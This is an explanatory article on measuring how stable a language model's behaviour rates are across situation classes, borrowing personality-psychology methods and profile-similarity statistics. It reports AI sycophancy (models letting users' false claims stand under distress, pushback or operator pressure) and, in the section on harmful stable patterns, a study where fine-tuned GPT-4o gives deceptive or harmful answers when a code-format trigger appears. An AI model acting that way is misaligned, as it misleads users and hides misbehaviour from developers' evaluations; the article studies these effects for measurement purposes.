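# Estimating the stability of a language model's situation profile

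## What is a situation profile, and when does it count as stable?

A situation profile lists how often a language model shows one particular behaviour in each of several kinds of situation. Developers train models to follow certain values, such as honesty or refusing to help with crimes, but how often a model's replies follow a value can depend on the circumstances. For example, a model may correct a factual mistake that a user makes in passing, but let the same mistake stand when the user is upset.

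To build one, a researcher picks a behaviour and a handful of situation classes. A situation class is a kind of situation with a feature that the researcher thinks will matter, such as "the user is distressed". For each class she writes scenarios, which are concrete prompts or tasks with that feature, and sends each scenario to the model, usually several times, because replies vary by chance. She then counts the share of replies that show the behaviour. With K classes the result is a vector of K rates,

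p = (p₁, p₂, …, p_K),

where p_k is the probability that the model shows the behaviour, given a scenario from class k. If a judge grades the replies on a scale instead of ticking yes or no, mean scores take the place of rates.

The profile is stable if measuring it again gives the same pattern. There are several ways to repeat the measurement, and a model's profile may be stable under one but not another.

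### If this situation, then this behaviour

The idea of a situation profile comes from personality psychology. For most of the twentieth century, researchers who studied a trait such as friendliness looked for a single quantity per person and treated variation between situations as error to average out. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that this discards some of the most characteristic information about a person. They plotted two people's probability of one type of behaviour across several situations, and asked whether each person's line would keep the same ups and downs, as well as the same overall height, if measured again. A recurring pattern amounts to a set of "if … then …" rules. For example, a particular child might turn verbally aggressive if an adult warns him, but not if another child approaches him kindly. Mischel and Shoda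 called such a pattern a behavioural signature, and their main evidence came from observations of children at a summer camp. A later summary, *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality*, reports that people have stable patterns across situations in addition to stable overall levels of a behaviour.

A researcher can use the profile for a language model without claiming that the model has a personality. Mischel and Shoda explained human signatures by goals, feelings and expectations, but a researcher can use the vector of rates without that explanation. The older dispute about how far traits explain behaviour still applies. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) points out that many moral benchmarks for language models assume that a model has stable values or character traits. Some philosophers and psychologists reject the same assumption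 about people, citing experiments in which incidental things such as the smell of cinnamon rolls affected how helpful people were.

Earlier studies had mostly defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or an arithmetic test. Mischel and Shoda recommended using psychological features instead, such as criticism from a partner, because the same feature occurs in many places and so supports predictions about new ones. They warned that if a feature matters to the researcher but means nothing to the people under study, the resulting pattern will be unstable and meaningless.

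So every situation class is a hypothesis that can be wrong. For example, in the experiments of *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's incorrect opinion 63.7% of the time on average, but presenting the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced student of the subject changed that rate by no more than 4.4% for any model. Classes based on stated expertise would have given those models an almost flat profile. Distress has somewhat better support. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training for warmth. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 6.8 percentage points on ordinary questions, 11 points when the user expressed a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user expressed both a false belief and an emotion, so the emotion itself may add little.

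### Three invented models

Suppose the behaviour of interest is correcting a user's false claim, and there are four situation classes. In casual chat, the user makes the claim in passing. Under claimed expertise, the user claims to know the field. Under distress, the user is upset. In the last class, the operator (the company that built a product on the model) has used the model's standing instructions to ask it to be agreeable. All the figures here are invented.

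| Situation class | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Claimed expertise | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Distress | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Operator asks for agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models differ in level, with Model A correcting most on average and Model C least. They also differ in pattern. Model A corrects a self-described expert more often than a distressed user (0.70 against 0.50), Model B does the reverse (0.40 against 0.60), and Model C treats the two alike. A distressed user would therefore get more corrections from Model B than from Model A, although Model A has the higher average. All three models correct most in casual chat and least when the operator asks for agreeableness, so the steep drop in Model A's last row is not peculiar to that model.

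Suppose the developer retrains Model A and the new version scores 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. The average is still 0.60, so a developer who tracks only the average would conclude that the trained value had survived, even though the pattern across situations had reversed. A model that corrected 60% of false claims in every situation would also average 0.60. A developer therefore cannot tell from an average alone whether a value depends on the situation in the same way each time.

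Another weakness of the average is that it depends on the mix of situations. The table weights the four classes equally. If 70% of conversations were casual chat and the other three classes made up 10% each, Model A's average would be 0.78 without any change in the model.

Real data show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's Claude models what to do in their own lives. Anthropic used a language model to grade the conversations automatically for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. The overall rate was 9%, but it was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. The grader may have misclassified some conversations, but that alone is unlikely to explain such wide gaps.

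Topics such as relationships are close to what Mischel and Shoda would have called places and activities, and Anthropic looked for features underneath them. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% in other domains. The sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations with pushback and 9% in those without. Pushback is therefore a plausible situation class, but it does not account for the 25% sycophancy rate in relationship conversations. If the rates of 18% and 9% held in every domain, pushback in 21% of conversations would give a sycophancy rate of only about 11%. Some other feature must be raising the rate, and Anthropic suggests it is that the model gets only one side of the story.

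### Four claims of stability

"Model A's profile is stable" can mean any of four things. They differ in what the researcher holds fixed and what she lets vary.

| Stable across | Held fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | The model's weights, the scenarios, their wording, the sampling settings | The random seed behind each reply |
| Paraphrases | The weights and the content of each scenario | The wording |
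| Scenario sets | The weights and the situation classes | The concrete scenarios that stand for each class |
| Checkpoints | The situation classes and, in the cleanest design, the exact prompts | The weights |

A run is one sampled reply to a prompt. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer may save many checkpoints during training and others after later updates.

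Establishing one of these claims does not establish the next. Suppose that Model A gives in to distressed users only when the prompt contains the word "devastated", and that half of the distress prompts contain it. Fresh runs of those prompts will return 0.50 every time, so the profile will look stable. But the rate will change if the prompts are reworded so that more or fewer of them contain the word.

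Or suppose the pattern survives rewording, but every distress scenario involves a medical claim, while the casual ones are about film and sport. The 0.50 may then reflect how the model handles medicine. Rewording can't reveal this because the questions stay medical; only new scenarios, with distressed people who are wrong about other things, would show it. Even if the pattern carries over to new scenarios, it has been shown for only one set of weights, and the next round of training can change it.

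A profile can be stable across checkpoints without being stable across prompts. Two checkpoints can give nearly identical rates on the same forty "distress" prompts even though forty new ones would have produced a different pattern in both. In that case the researcher has shown that the model's handling of those forty prompts changed little after an update, but not that "distress" was the right name for what they had in common.

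Each claim can also be about either level or pattern. If an update lowers all four of Model A's rates by 0.10, the pattern persists but the level changes. When a study reports only "stability", readers can't tell which of the two it tested.

### Trait profiles are something else

Most published "profiles" of language models are trait or value profiles rather than situation profiles. They list scores on scales such as agreeableness, fairness or dominance. A trait profile can show that a model scores higher on agreeableness than on dominance, but not whether the model is less agreeable with experts than with people in distress.

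In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English, and scored the answers on 20 dimensions. Scores from repeated runs agreed well. A classifier matched a new run to the right model about 84% of the time, where guessing would give 11%. Its best accuracy was 78% when trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones, and 73% in the other direction. Rewording the instructions barely changed the scores of some models but clearly changed those of others. This last result is hard to interpret because the team used one wording in April 2026 and the other in June, and the models behind the providers' interfaces may have changed in between.

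Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, were more pessimistic about the same kind of score. In their tests, the models' questionnaire results varied more between sittings than people's did, and rewording the items made the answers inconsistent. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues compared models with people, while Shao and colleagues compared the variation across each model's reruns with the differences between models. A model's scores can vary more than a person's and still make it easy to identify among nine models.

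A model's questionnaire answers about itself may also not match what it does. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested choices instead of self-descriptions. They wrote 3,200 scenarios in which a model had to take one of two sensible courses of action, covering 20 facets of character such as organization, financial risk-taking and modesty. The scenarios came in four registers: deciding for itself, giving everyday advice, advising on a task and carrying out a task. The models' questionnaire scores differed from their actual choice rates by an average of 22.7 percentage points.

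The same study shows that a model's profile can be stable across scenarios of the same kind yet sometimes change greatly with the setting. Within a register, the researchers split the scenarios into halves and correlated a model's 20-facet profile in one half with its profile in the other. The mean correlation was 0.933. Between registers, the same model's profile correlated at 0.76 on average, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97.

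The entries are still facets of character. A situation profile instead lists the model's rate on one facet in each of the four registers. The highest and lowest of these four rates differed by 23.4 points on average, so there is variation to study. However, the correlations that Liu and colleagues report are for the list of 20 facets, so they do not show whether the pattern across the four registers would recur.

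*Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) explicitly applies Mischel and Shoda's theory to language models. The team prompted two small open models to act out personality traits and recorded which internal units became active on different topics. Questions on the same topic produced similar activity, which they interpret as a stable link between situation and behaviour. This evidence is indirect, because the personalities came from the prompt and the team measured activations rather than response rates. The plot that shows the clusters also relies on linear discriminant analysis, which finds the view of the data that best separates groups the analyst has already labelled, so some separation was to be expected.

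*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) provides data in the right form. It put 350 prompts in seven categories to eight variants of Google's Gemini models, and a judge model scored the sycophancy of each reply from 1 to 5. The categories include false statements backed by a claim of authority, requests for approval of a lifestyle choice, and open demands for praise. Without a protective instruction, replies to demands for praise averaged 3.27, compared with 1.72 for replies to requests for help with something unethical. These averages pool the variants, so they show what the Gemini models have in common but little about any one of them. The scoring also had little independent checking, since the judge was one of the eight variants and the five human raters were Keough, three members of his family and one other person.

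### Stable patterns can be bad ones

A profile can be stable without being good. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) lists as a limitation that a higher consistency score is not evidence of better reasoning. Model C would be as stable as Model A if it reliably let nine in ten false claims pass whenever an operator asked it to be agreeable.

A repeatable pattern can also be harmful. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful answers and code with hidden security flaws. On standard test questions, the copies gave harmful or deceptive answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture. When the prompt also told the model to format its answer as code, the rate for that mixture rose to 25%. These figures are averages over several training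 runs with different random seeds, so the result doesn't come from one unusual copy. The models had learned a conditional rule that their developers would want to remove.

A profile of 1.00 in every row may not be ideal for correcting false claims. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations between eight widely used models and a simulated user who pressed a point. They graded separately whether the model held to the facts and whether it acknowledged what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances. When the models were told to put accuracy first, they gave in less but became colder. Model A's score under distress could rise from 0.50 to 0.90 in the same way, and the profile would show the improvement but not the loss of warmth.

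Their grading rules also imply that a good model should not respond the same way to every kind of pressure. A user who insists, pleads distress or cites seniority has given the model no reason to abandon a well-supported position, but a user who produces new evidence has. If the behaviour under study were "changes its position", the ideal profile would be near zero in the first three situations and high in the fourth.

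## What did research on people find about stable situation profiles?

The idea of a behavioural signature grew out of a puzzle about how consistently people behave across situations. Psychologists expected that a person who was more talkative or more honest than others in one situation would also be more so in the next. To check this, they computed a cross-situational consistency coefficient, which is the correlation between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another across a group of people. It is high when people keep roughly the same rank order in both.

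People's behavior in one situation turned out to correlate only weakly with their behavior in another. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes a 1929 study in which Theodore Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp and kept daily records of things such as how much of the time a boy talked at table. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, so a boy's rank in one situation accounted for only about 2% of the variation between boys in another. Other researchers kept finding much the same for the next fifty years.

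### Average the situations, or study the pattern

Psychologists responded in two ways. Most treated the variation between situations as noise and averaged it out. A standard result, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the effect of averaging. If behaviour in single situations correlates at r, and the situations are interchangeable samples of the same trait, then an average over n situations should correlate with another such average at

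nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With Newcomb's r of 0.14 and n of 21, this comes to 0.77. So people can show stable differences overall even when their behavior in one situation is only very weakly correlated with their behavior in another.

Data on feelings fit this account. In Diener and Larsen (1984), *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, 42 people reported how they felt on a total of 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were rarely very consistent across situations, but people's average levels tended to be.

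But a person's average may also be steady because her circumstances are, since people spend much of their lives in recurring situations. *Distinguishing simple and residual consistencies in functionally equivalent and non-equivalent situations* (Horstmann, Rauthmann and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a man whose colleagues from other universities see him only at conference dinners, where he is always the first to dance. These colleagues can't tell whether he likes dancing in general or dances only at conference dinners.

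The other response was to ask whether the variation itself repeats. Mischel imagines two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly towards people who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. If each person shows the same pattern every time someone observes him, the pattern can't be due to chance.

A study of 63 students at Carleton College gave an early hint that such patterns exist. Over a semester, observers recorded how conscientious the students were in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. How conscientious a student was compared with the others varied a good deal between kinds of situation but was fairly stable over time within each kind. Mischel and Shoda later reanalysed the data and found that students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations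 than the rest. However, their situation profiles correlated over time at about 0.5 on average, compared with close to zero for students who considered themselves inconsistent.

### The summer camp study

Shoda, Mischel and Wright published the main test in 1994, and Mischel and Shoda report its method and results. The test took place at a six-week residential summer camp that treated children aged 7 to 13 for behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours.

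The researchers first had to decide what counted as a situation. They asked children and staff to describe particular campers, in enough detail that a listener would "know him as well as you do", and recorded the answers. People often qualified what they said, for instance with "when someone teases him about his glasses". A cluster analysis, which sorts items into groups by similarity, showed that these qualifications turned mainly on whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. From this the researchers chose five situations:

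- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child;
- an adult warned the child;
- an adult gave the child "time out", a temporary ban from the group's activity;
- another child made friendly contact;
- an adult praised the child.

For each situation they measured how often a child responded with verbal aggression, physical aggression, whining, compliance or prosocial (friendly and helpful) talk. They then standardised each figure within its situation:

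z = (x − m) / s,

where x is how often this child showed the behaviour in that situation, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation over all the children in the same situation. A z of 0 means that the child behaved as the average camper did. If teasing makes nearly every child more aggressive, the shared increase goes into m and drops out of the individual profiles. What remains is how a child's pattern departs from the usual one.

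To test stability, the researchers divided the occasions into two sets, so that each child had two profiles based on different incidents of teasing, praise and so on. They correlated each child's two profiles and averaged the correlations over children. If the departures from the usual pattern were only noise, the average should be about zero. The researchers also repeated the analysis with only the three unpleasant situations, to see whether children distinguished between situations that were more alike.

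| Behaviour | Mean stability, all five situations | Mean stability, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | could not be computed | 0.32 |

Profiles of verbal aggression and compliance were moderately stable, even among the unpleasant situations alone, while profiles of prosocial talk were barely stable. The stability coefficient for whining fell almost to zero without the two pleasant situations, so its stability may have come mostly from the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant situations. The researchers could not compute a coefficient across all five situations for physical aggression because only one child all summer became physically aggressive when praised, which left almost no variation between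 children to standardise.

These averages are better evidence than any one child's result, because chance highs and lows tend to cancel in an average over many children. Mischel and Shoda use the verbal aggression of two children as examples. Child 9 was on average more than two standard deviations above the norm when an adult warned him, and his two profiles correlated at 0.89. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child approached him kindly, and his profiles correlated at 0.49. But a correlation over five situations is very imprecise. If both of a child's profiles were independent, normally distributed noise, they would still correlate at 0.49 or higher about one time in five, so Child 28's result alone can't show that his profile was stable. With three situations, noise would produce a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 in about 29% of children.

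The study was also limited to one camp during one summer, so the coefficients cover weeks rather than years. The children had come for help with aggression and self-control, and their patterns of aggression may be easier to detect than those of other children. The standardised profiles depend on the other children at the camp, so Child 9 would have received different scores for the same behaviour among calmer children.

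The researchers still averaged over incidents, but they disagreed with the trait researchers about which incidents belong in the same average. Each point in a profile is an average over many incidents of one kind. With only one or two incidents per situation, noise would have hidden the pattern.

### Later tests of the idea

Observers at a camp get to know the children, and an observer who has decided that a boy resents adults may see resentment each time an adult speaks to him. Borkenau, Riemann and colleagues (2006), in *Genetic and environmental influences on Person x Situation profiles*, guarded against this by using different judges for each task. They observed 300 pairs of adult twins, 168 identical and 132 fraternal, in 15 tasks. The ratings came from 120 judges who never met the twins in person. Each judge rated only one twin of each pair in only one task, with four judges per twin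 per task, so an impression formed in one task could not affect the ratings for another.

The team then compared the profiles of the twins in each pair. They estimated that genes accounted for about 25% of the reliable person-by-situation interaction, meaning the repeatable differences in how people respond to particular situations, beyond differences in their overall levels. Growing up in the same family contributed almost nothing. The genetic contribution is indirect evidence that the patterns are real, since noise in the ratings would not make identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. A retest is still needed, because the resemblance between twins doesn't measure how well one person's profile would recur.

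Horstmann and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether people respond consistently to a kind of situation once their general traits are taken into account. In their example, the man's love of dancing might fully explain why he dances at two conference dinners. If he dances more at both than you would expect from his love of dancing alone, something about conference dinners also matters. The researchers call this second kind of agreement residual consistency.

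In four studies with 671 people in total, participants first rated their own traits. In two of the studies they then said how they would feel and act in written situations on separate occasions, and in the other two they reported on their daily lives. Participants showed residual consistency, and its level depended on how similar the situations were in the features or meanings that matter for behaviour. This is what one would expect if people have stable responses to kinds of situation. However, the data are self-reports, and people may describe themselves consistently without acting consistently.

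*Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency* (Sherman, Nave and Funder, 2010) followed 202 students on four occasions over four weeks. Both the students' personalities and the similarity between situations helped predict how consistently the students behaved.

The evidence is less clear on whether some people are more consistent than others. In Diener and Larsen's data, people whose feelings matched well between two situations also tended to show a good match between two others. Horstmann and colleagues found that consistency in one trait was only weakly linked to consistency in another. These results are compatible because the first compares pairs of situations and the second compares traits. A stable profile for one behaviour therefore gives little reason to expect a stable profile for another.

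Other researchers have replaced separate situation classes with graded features, such as how pleasant or demanding a situation is. They estimate a slope for each person, called a situational contingency, such as how much more sociable the person becomes as situations become more pleasant. Kuper, Breil and colleagues (2022), in *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states*, studied these slopes in 952 people with 32,052 assessments, an average of only about 34 per person.

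Kuper notes that earlier studies almost always relied on a single method, often self-report, in *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, a project that the German Research Foundation (DFG) lists as running since 2024. When the same person rates both the situation and her reaction to it, the way she uses rating scales can make the two appear connected.

Standard materials avoid part of this problem, because everyone faces the same situations. *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions* used 62 pictures and 62 first-person videos in two online studies with 622 and 818 participants. People differed greatly in which situations brought out which states, and noticeably in their contingencies. But interactions between specific traits, such as extraversion, and specific features of the situation were very small. Someone's scores on broad traits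 are therefore a poor guide to which situations will affect her unusually, and a researcher has to observe her responses to the situations themselves to find out.

### Trait profiles over several years

The largest study of profile stability measured trait profiles, so its results do not show whether people's responses to situations persist. Wright and Jackson (2022), in *Are Some People More Consistent?*, used surveys of 21,616 people in Germany, Australia, the United States and the Netherlands. Participants rated themselves on five broad traits, using statements or adjectives such as "talkative" or "orderly", at least four times over periods of up to 12 years. Wright and Jackson correlated each person's full set of answers in one survey with their answers in another.

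The average correlation between a person's profiles in the first two surveys was 0.59 to 0.69, depending on the country. Part of that similarity came from what people have in common, since most people agree with many of the same statements about themselves. When Wright and Jackson paired each person's answers with a random stranger's, the correlation was still 0.27 to 0.40. After they subtracted the average answer to each item, strangers' profiles correlated at zero and a person's own at 0.44 to 0.51, which shows that part of a person's distinctive pattern of traits lasts for years.

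The corrected figures are close to the camp's 0.47 for verbal aggression, but this means little because they come from self-descriptions, while the camp's figure comes from observed behaviour in five situations. Wright and Jackson warn against comparing raw profile correlations even between their own four surveys, because the values depend on details such as the direction in which the researcher scores a trait.

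Stability also differed greatly between people. Some people's profiles hardly changed from one survey to the next, while others' changed a great deal each time. Average correlations were 0.05 to 0.11 lower among people aged 30 or younger in the three surveys that included them.

### When the level is stable but the pattern is not

Intelligence tests show that a stable overall score can come without a stable pattern of subtest scores. A battery such as the Wechsler scales contains a dozen or so subtests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and copying designs with blocks. The overall score is very stable, and earlier research that Wright and Jackson cite found intelligence to be slightly more stable than personality traits. Many school psychologists have also used a child's highs and lows across the subtests to identify her strengths and weaknesses. But when researchers retest the same children,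 these patterns often fail to recur, so a child who was weakest in arithmetic the first time may be weakest in something else the second time.

Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose two subtests have equal spread and each has a reliability of 0.85, meaning that 85% of the variation between children in its scores would recur on an equivalent test. Suppose also that the two correlate at 0.65, because children who do well on one tend to do well on the other. These figures are invented but not unusual. The reliability of the children's average over the two subtests is then about 0.91, while the reliability of the difference between the subtests is

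(0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

The difference between two subtest scores is less reliable than their average, because subtraction removes what the subtests share and keeps the noise from both, whereas averaging cancels some of the noise. The same would happen with language models if those that correct false claims most often in casual chat also did so most often with distressed users. A researcher could then rank the models' averages reliably and still be wrong about which model does unusually badly with distressed users.

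The camp results show that patterns sometimes do recur. Whether they recur depends on how large the real differences between patterns are compared with the noise in each point. In research on people, this has varied with the behaviour and the situations, so a researcher has to measure twice to find out.

### What carries over to language models

A researcher who studies a language model avoids several difficulties that psychologists face. She can send the same prompts to every model, so differences in their everyday circumstances can't explain a steady average. If she starts a new conversation each time and switches off memory features, earlier scenarios can't affect later replies, as they can when a person gets tired or guesses what the study is looking for. She can also present a situation whenever she wants, while the camp researchers had to wait for a child to be teased. With 1,000 independent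 replies to a prompt on which the true rate is 0.50, the standard error, or typical sampling error, is about 0.016. She can therefore estimate one model's profile on her chosen prompts far more precisely than the camp researchers could estimate one child's.

But a thousand replies to one prompt all repeat the same occasion. In the camp study, the second time a child was teased, the words were different and perhaps the other child was too, so the study tested stability across scenario sets, not just across runs. The closest equivalent for a model is to split the scenarios of each class between two profiles, as Liu and colleagues did for their 20 facets of character.

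Standardising within situations works for models too, but it requires a group to supply the mean and the standard deviation. A study may include only eight or ten models, several of them from the same developer, and adding or dropping one can noticeably change the others' scores. If every model always refuses a certain kind of request, the standard deviation for that kind is zero and the scores can't be divided by it. The camp data had a similar problem, since physical aggression under praise was almost absent.

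Researchers can easily copy part of Borkenau and colleagues' separation of judges by having a judge model grade each reply without access to replies from other situation classes. But if the same model grades every reply, its biases will affect all the grades, so 120 separate gradings are not equivalent to grades from 120 independent judges. For example, a bias against gentle wording could lower every model's score in distress situations.

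The camp's interviews are harder to reproduce with a model. Children and staff could say which features of a situation mattered because they had watched one another for weeks. A model's account of what affects it is weaker evidence, because Liu and colleagues found that questionnaire scores differed greatly from actual choices. A better substitute is a pilot study in which the researcher adds or removes one feature, such as the user's distress, and checks whether the replies change.

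The camp's significance tests do not transfer well to language models either. They treat the children as a sample from a larger population, and averaging over many children makes up for the imprecision of each child's correlation. A handful of related models is a poor sample of language models in general, and collecting more replies from each model won't improve the sample or add situation classes. Even if the researcher measures five rates perfectly, the profile has only five points and doesn't show what the model would do in a sixth kind of situation.

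Finally, a child at camp grows, learns and receives treatment between June and August, so a pattern that lasts the summer has persisted through real changes in the child. A model with fixed weights, by contrast, does not change between sessions, even if they are months apart. If its rates shift by more than chance would explain, the researcher should look for a change in the settings, the prompts or the software around the model, or for an unannounced update from the provider.

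## How is the shape of a profile separated from its overall level?

When a researcher measures a profile twice, the two lists of rates can differ in three ways. The model may show the behaviour more or less often overall, its rates may vary more or less between situations, or its highs and lows may fall in different situations. Psychologists call these three features elevation (or level), scatter and shape. Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, credits the division to a 1949 paper by Raymond Cattell.

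For a profile x with K situation classes, the elevation x̄ is the mean of the K values. The scatter is

S_x = √[(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (x_K − x̄)²],

which is the standard deviation of the values within the profile multiplied by √K, as *Person-Target Profiling* (2003), a set of workshop slides, points out. The shape is what remains after the researcher subtracts the elevation from each value and divides by the scatter. For the invented Model A, with rates of 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, the shape is (0.67, 0.22, −0.22, −0.67). For Model B, with rates of 0.80, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.20, it is (0.67, −0.22, 0.22, −0.67).

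Budescu defines shape more loosely, as only the rank order of the values. With four classes and no ties, there are just 24 possible shapes. Models A and B differ in shape under either definition, because A corrects self-described experts more often than distressed users and B does the opposite.

### Splitting the distance between two profiles

Cronbach and Gleser (1953), in *Assessing similarity between profiles*, proposed adding up the squared differences between corresponding scores:

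D² = (x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_K − y_K)².

To see how elevation, scatter and shape contribute, write each value as the profile's mean plus a deviation, so that x_k = x̄ + a_k and y_k = ȳ + b_k. Each difference is then (x̄ − ȳ) + (a_k − b_k). When these are squared and summed, the cross terms vanish because the deviations within a profile add up to zero. This leaves

D² = K(x̄ − ȳ)² + Σ(a_k − b_k)².

The last sum equals S_x² + S_y² − 2S_xS_y·r, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two profiles. Adding and subtracting 2S_xS_y gives the full split:

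D² = K(x̄ − ȳ)² + (S_x − S_y)² + 2S_xS_y(1 − r).

The three terms measure the differences in elevation, scatter and shape, in that order.

Models A and B differ by 0.10, 0.30, −0.10 and 0.10 in the four situations, so D² is 0.12. Their means differ by 0.10, which contributes 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Both have a scatter of √0.20, or about 0.45, so the scatter term is zero. The profiles correlate at 0.80, so the shape term is 2 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.08, which is two thirds of the squared distance.

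D² alone doesn't distinguish a difference in shape from a difference in level. Lowering every rate in Model A's profile by about 0.17 would also produce a squared distance of 0.12 from the original, although the shape would be identical.

The shape term also depends on scatter. Suppose one model has rates of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49, and another has 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51. Their shapes are opposites, but D² is only 0.0016 because both profiles are nearly flat. A completely flat profile has zero scatter, so no correlation can be computed. *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads* (Carlier, Karch and colleagues, 2024) warns that even for ordinary profiles, the three features are statistically intertwined and no measure can isolate one of them completely.

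### What each index leaves out

The table compares Model A with four other profiles. The first is Model A with every rate lowered by 0.10. The second has the same mean as Model A but deviations half as large, with rates of 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45. The third is Model B, and the fourth is the retrained version of Model A, with its rates in reverse order.

| Model A compared with | Difference in means | Pearson | Spearman | D² | Double-entry intraclass correlation |
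|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lowered by 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| A, with half the scatter | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| A, reversed | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.80 | −1.00 |

The difference in means does not reflect the reversal, and the two correlations do not reflect the changes in elevation and scatter. Covariance, which Budescu also discusses, is unaffected by elevation but depends on scatter.

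D² responds to all three features, but its size is hard to interpret. Dividing it by K and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square difference, a typical gap per situation, which is 0.17 for Models A and B. Budescu instead divides the distance by the largest distance the scales allow, which gives the same result for rates between 0 and 1.

The double-entry intraclass correlation puts D² on a scale from −1 to 1. The researcher lists each pair of values twice, once as (x, y) and once as (y, x), and computes a Pearson correlation over all 2K pairs. The result equals

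1 − D² / [S_x² + S_y² + K(x̄ − ȳ)²/2].

The double-entry intraclass correlation reaches 1 only if the two profiles are identical. The documentation of CRAN's *Package 'iccde'*, which computes this index, cites a 2010 paper by Michael Furr and recommends standardising the scores first if they come from different personality scales. This is unnecessary for a situation profile, because its entries are all rates of the same behaviour.

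The scoring direction also doesn't affect correlations between situation profiles, although it does affect those between trait profiles. If a researcher counts uncorrected claims instead of corrected ones, every rate p becomes 1 − p in both profiles, and neither D² nor the correlations change.

The choice of index can change which of two models appears more similar to a third. Model C, with rates of 0.70, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10, is farther from Model A than Model B is (D² is 0.18 for C and 0.12 for B), mostly because C corrects less often overall. But C's profile is closer to A's in shape, with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for B.

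Distance and correlation can also rank real models differently. In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) gave 12 language models a personality questionnaire that companies use in hiring. The models rated 216 statements from 1 to 9, and the researchers compared these ratings with a set of reference answers. By root-mean-square difference, GPT-5-chat was the farthest from the reference, at 2.78, followed by Qwen3-32B at 2.67. By Pearson correlation, Qwen3-32B was the least similar, at 0.16, compared with 0.36 for GPT-5-chat. GPT-5-chat matched the pattern of the reference answers somewhat better than Qwen3-32B did, but its ratings were farther from them.

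Researchers disagree about which correlation to use for shape. Carlier and colleagues applied 43 similarity measures to five emotion datasets and grouped the measures by how closely their results agreed. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks of the values, was grouped with other rank-based measures in every dataset. The Pearson correlation was grouped with different measures in different datasets, so Carlier and colleagues advise against using it. However, this inconsistency doesn't show that its results are wrong. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* used the Pearson correlation because it usually performs nearly as well as the alternatives.

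Rank correlations are less useful for short profiles. With four situation classes and no ties, a Spearman correlation can take only 11 different values, and tiny differences in the rates can change it a lot. For example, the profiles (0.90, 0.14, 0.12, 0.10) and (0.90, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14) have a Pearson correlation of 0.997 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.20. The Pearson value mostly reflects the one high rate in both profiles, while the Spearman value gives gaps of 0.02, which could easily be sampling error, as much weight as the large gap. Carlier and colleagues suggest computing two very different measures and checking whether they support the same conclusion. If they don't, a plot of the two profiles will usually show why.

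### One model's place in the group

The indices so far compare two whole profiles. A researcher may also want to know whether the models keep their relative positions in a single situation class when she measures it again. She can correlate the two sets of rates across models, but the correlation won't show which models changed position.

Asendorpf (1990), in *The Measurement of Individual Consistency*, solved this problem for studies of people with the coefficient

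I = 1 − (z_x − z_y)² / 2,

where z_x and z_y are one person's standard scores within the group on the two measurements. The average of I over the group is exactly the correlation. Someone who keeps the same relative position scores 1, and there is no lower limit.

Asendorpf's example is the shyness of 68 preschool children when they approached other children, observed in two successive years. The correlation between the years was a moderate 0.40, but stability varied widely among the children. One child, with standard scores of 2.78 and 2.50, had an individual consistency of 0.96, while another went from 2.32 to −1.77 and had a consistency of −7.36. Because such extreme values can dominate an average, Asendorpf also offers a transformation that brings the distribution closer to normal.

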